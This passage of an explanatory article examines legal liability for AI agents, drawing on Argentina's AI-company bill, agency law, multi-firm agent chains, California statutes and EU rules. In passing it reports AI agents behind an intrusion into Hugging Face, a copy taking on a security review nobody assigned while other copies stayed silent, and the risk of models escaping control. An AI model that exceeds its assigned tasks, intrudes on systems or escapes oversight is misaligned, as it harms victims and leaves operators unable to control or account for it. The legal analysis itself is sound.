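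The bill also creates the decentralised autonomous company, which AI would manage and which could hire people for particular tasks. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister responsible for the reform, told a Senate committee, "Will this work? We don't know," but added that it was worth trying, according to Convergencia Latina.

The bill still requires people in several roles. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) explains that a decentralised company would need a human representative to sign certain documents, and a compliance officer wherever rules against money laundering apply. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations when it is founded. If that liability covers only the founding period, it won't help someone the AIs harm two years later. A director who configures or supervises an AI system would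 still be answerable for what it does.

In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib welcome the bill's rule that an automated company must pay for harm its AI agents cause. But they argue that a victim must first find the company, and that the bill lacks the register of credentials and the disclosure of owners this would require. They call the compulsory name "a label, not a leash". In their story, the word "Automated" on a contract would not have helped anyone trace the unknown agent.

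The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that removing accountable people from a company's decisions creates the kind of liability gap that company law is supposed to prevent. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari replied that the company burned the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

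Milei replied that a legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because regulators would be dealing with a named company instead of anonymous software. He and Harari could both be right. A named company gives a victim someone to sue, but the threat of prison, which makes human directors careful, has no effect on software. If the company is also short of money, the victim gains little from being able to sue it.

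The bill has moved slowly. A Senate hearing on 24 June ended without a committee report, and the opposition asked for measures to secure responsibility and traceability (Muñoz, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, 2026). In August the committee was still hearing experts, who disagreed, partly over matters unrelated to AI, such as whether the bill takes powers from the provinces (La Prensa, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*, 2026). The lower house, the Cámara de Diputados, has a separate bill, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, which also covers automated companies but adds provisions on human responsibility and identifying the real owners.

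### Keeping people and firms responsible

Other lawyers think existing law offers a better starting point. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote, holds that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when AI causes harm. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) combines the law of agency, which governs relationships where one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal), with economists' work on such relationships.

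Three problems recur when people delegate. The agent usually knows more than the principal about what it is doing, it has to use discretion, and it may not be loyal. Kolt illustrates them with a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user hasn't said which websites are acceptable, when the agent should report back or whether it may pass work to other agents. The engineer in the login job left a similar gap by not saying whether the copy that wrote the code could also review it.

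Principals normally deal with these problems through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that all three may fail with AI agents because their decisions are hard to interpret and they work at great speed and scale. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and settle liability for them. Arbel and colleagues see much the same limits but conclude that the law should also act on the AIs themselves.

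Part of American agency law already fits a team of copies fairly well. As *How to Count AIs* explains, an employer is liable if it directed or approved a wrongful act, or if it was careless in choosing or supervising the employee. A company that runs copies of a model decides how many to start, what each may do and which decisions need approval. So a court could find that the company supervised them carelessly even if the court didn't know which copy made the harmful choice.

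In practice, the transcripts would still matter. They could show that the company had received warnings, or that it had set a sensible rule which one copy broke in a way nobody could have expected. Companies would have a reason to keep records, because the second point would be hard to prove without them.

### Agents from several firms

Srinivasan argues in a June 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog that current rules assume a single AI system with a known developer, a business that deploys it and a user who directs it. But company X's orchestrator might give a login task to company Y's coding agent, which then calls on company Z's testing agent. Nobody chose this combination in advance, and the business that started the orchestrator may not know that the other two agents took part.

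She examines three legal doctrines that a victim might use. The rule on component parts deals with products whose manufacturer chose the parts beforehand, but here the orchestrator chose them during the job. An employer's liability for its employees depends on who authorised the work, which becomes unclear as agents pass the work from firm to firm. A victim who sues all three firms as joint wrongdoers has to show what each contributed, and probably can't without a record of every exchange.

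Most of these difficulties shrink when one firm runs all the copies:

| Question for the court | Agents from three firms | Copies that one firm runs |
|---|---|---|
| Who put the team together? | Possibly only the orchestrator, during the job | The firm that started the copies |
| Who authorised the work? | Unclear after the first handover | The same firm |
| How should the firms share the blame? | According to what each firm's agent did | There is only one firm, or two if another company developed the model |

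The answer to the last question can determine how much a victim recovers. Suppose she loses $900,000 and a court puts X's share of the fault at 50%, Y's at 30% and Z's at 20%, but X is bankrupt. If each firm pays only its own share, she gets a total of $450,000 from Y and Z. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole $900,000 from either Y or Z, even though Z was responsible for only a fifth of the harm. Srinivasan mentions both rules as options, along with a presumption that the orchestrator's developer bears the main responsibility. Here that developer is X, which can't pay.

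If one firm had run all three agents as copies of a model, it would owe the victim the same $900,000 however the court divided the fault among them. The firm would still learn from that division what to repair.

Using copies makes it easier to establish who is legally responsible only when the copies have the same operator. Thousands of businesses may run copies of the same Claude model, so a log that identifies an agent only as "Claude" shows who developed it but not who operates it. In the story of the defence contractor, the unknown agent's name and build number might match copies belonging to the householder, MeshBoost or somebody else. Three agents from different developers would have been easier to tell apart.

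Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record of every handover between agents, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would also need an identity traceable to its developer. For copies of one model, the identity would have to be traceable to the operator as well. The record would capture an orchestrator's assignments, but it could miss much of what happened in the login job, because copy A took on the security review without being assigned it, and copies B and C contributed by staying silent.

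### Rules in America, Britain and Singapore

A California law known as AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. Srinivasan objects that the law doesn't settle which company loses this defence when several firms' agents interact. The wording seems to cover all of them, but each could still argue that another firm's agent was the real cause. The victim would also have to prove the rest of her case.

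Another California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risk that a model will escape its developer's or user's control. Arbel and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify how to attribute such an escape when the model runs as millions of copies.

The American and Singaporean work on teams of agents that Srinivasan describes is mostly standards and guidance. The US standards agency NIST started an initiative on AI agents in February 2026 and made their identity and authentication a priority. The month before, Singapore had published what she calls the first government framework for AI agents. Engineers have also begun to agree on common formats for logging what agents do and how they communicate. In her view, a law that makes companies use these tools is still needed.

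Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving car can get authorisation only if a particular company takes responsibility for how it drives, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to work out which of the car's programs made the mistake. A similar rule could require one company to accept responsibility for a whole team of AI agents before the team starts work.

Liability can be much simpler when one company trains and runs all the agents, as OpenAI did in the July intrusion. Hugging Face would not have needed to find out which agent did what before deciding whom to sue. But someone first had to trace the agents to OpenAI, and that didn't happen until a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. In a negligence case, a court would probably look closely at how OpenAI had responded to the earlier message boards.

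### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, so that people can recognise risks and monitor how the systems work. Providers and the businesses that deploy the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires that people be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. The business that deploys the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

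Under the 2024 text, most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems that aren't part of another regulated product.

The Act lists as high-risk any AI system that allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits, but it has no similar entry for a system that allocates tasks among copies of itself. The login job would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules. If three copies sorted job applications, the high-risk rules would apply to the system as a whole, and its logs would have to help people recognise risks. The logs might well have to include a record of which copy did what, but the Act doesn't explicitly require this, or a record of why each copy got its task.

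The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so someone injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. If technical complexity makes the defect or its link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it, provided the victim shows it was likely. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

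These rules don't cover how copies divide their work, but they make that division less important for the victim. If a company sells a team of copies as one product, she has to show that the product was defective and harmed her, but not which copy went wrong. A company that can't explain how its copies divided the work may also find it harder to rebut a presumption against it.

The Directive wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it. It covers injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. The business in the login job couldn't rely on it either if a security fault exposed its company files. The business would have to use its contract with the supplier or national negligence law, where the records of what each copy did could decide the case.
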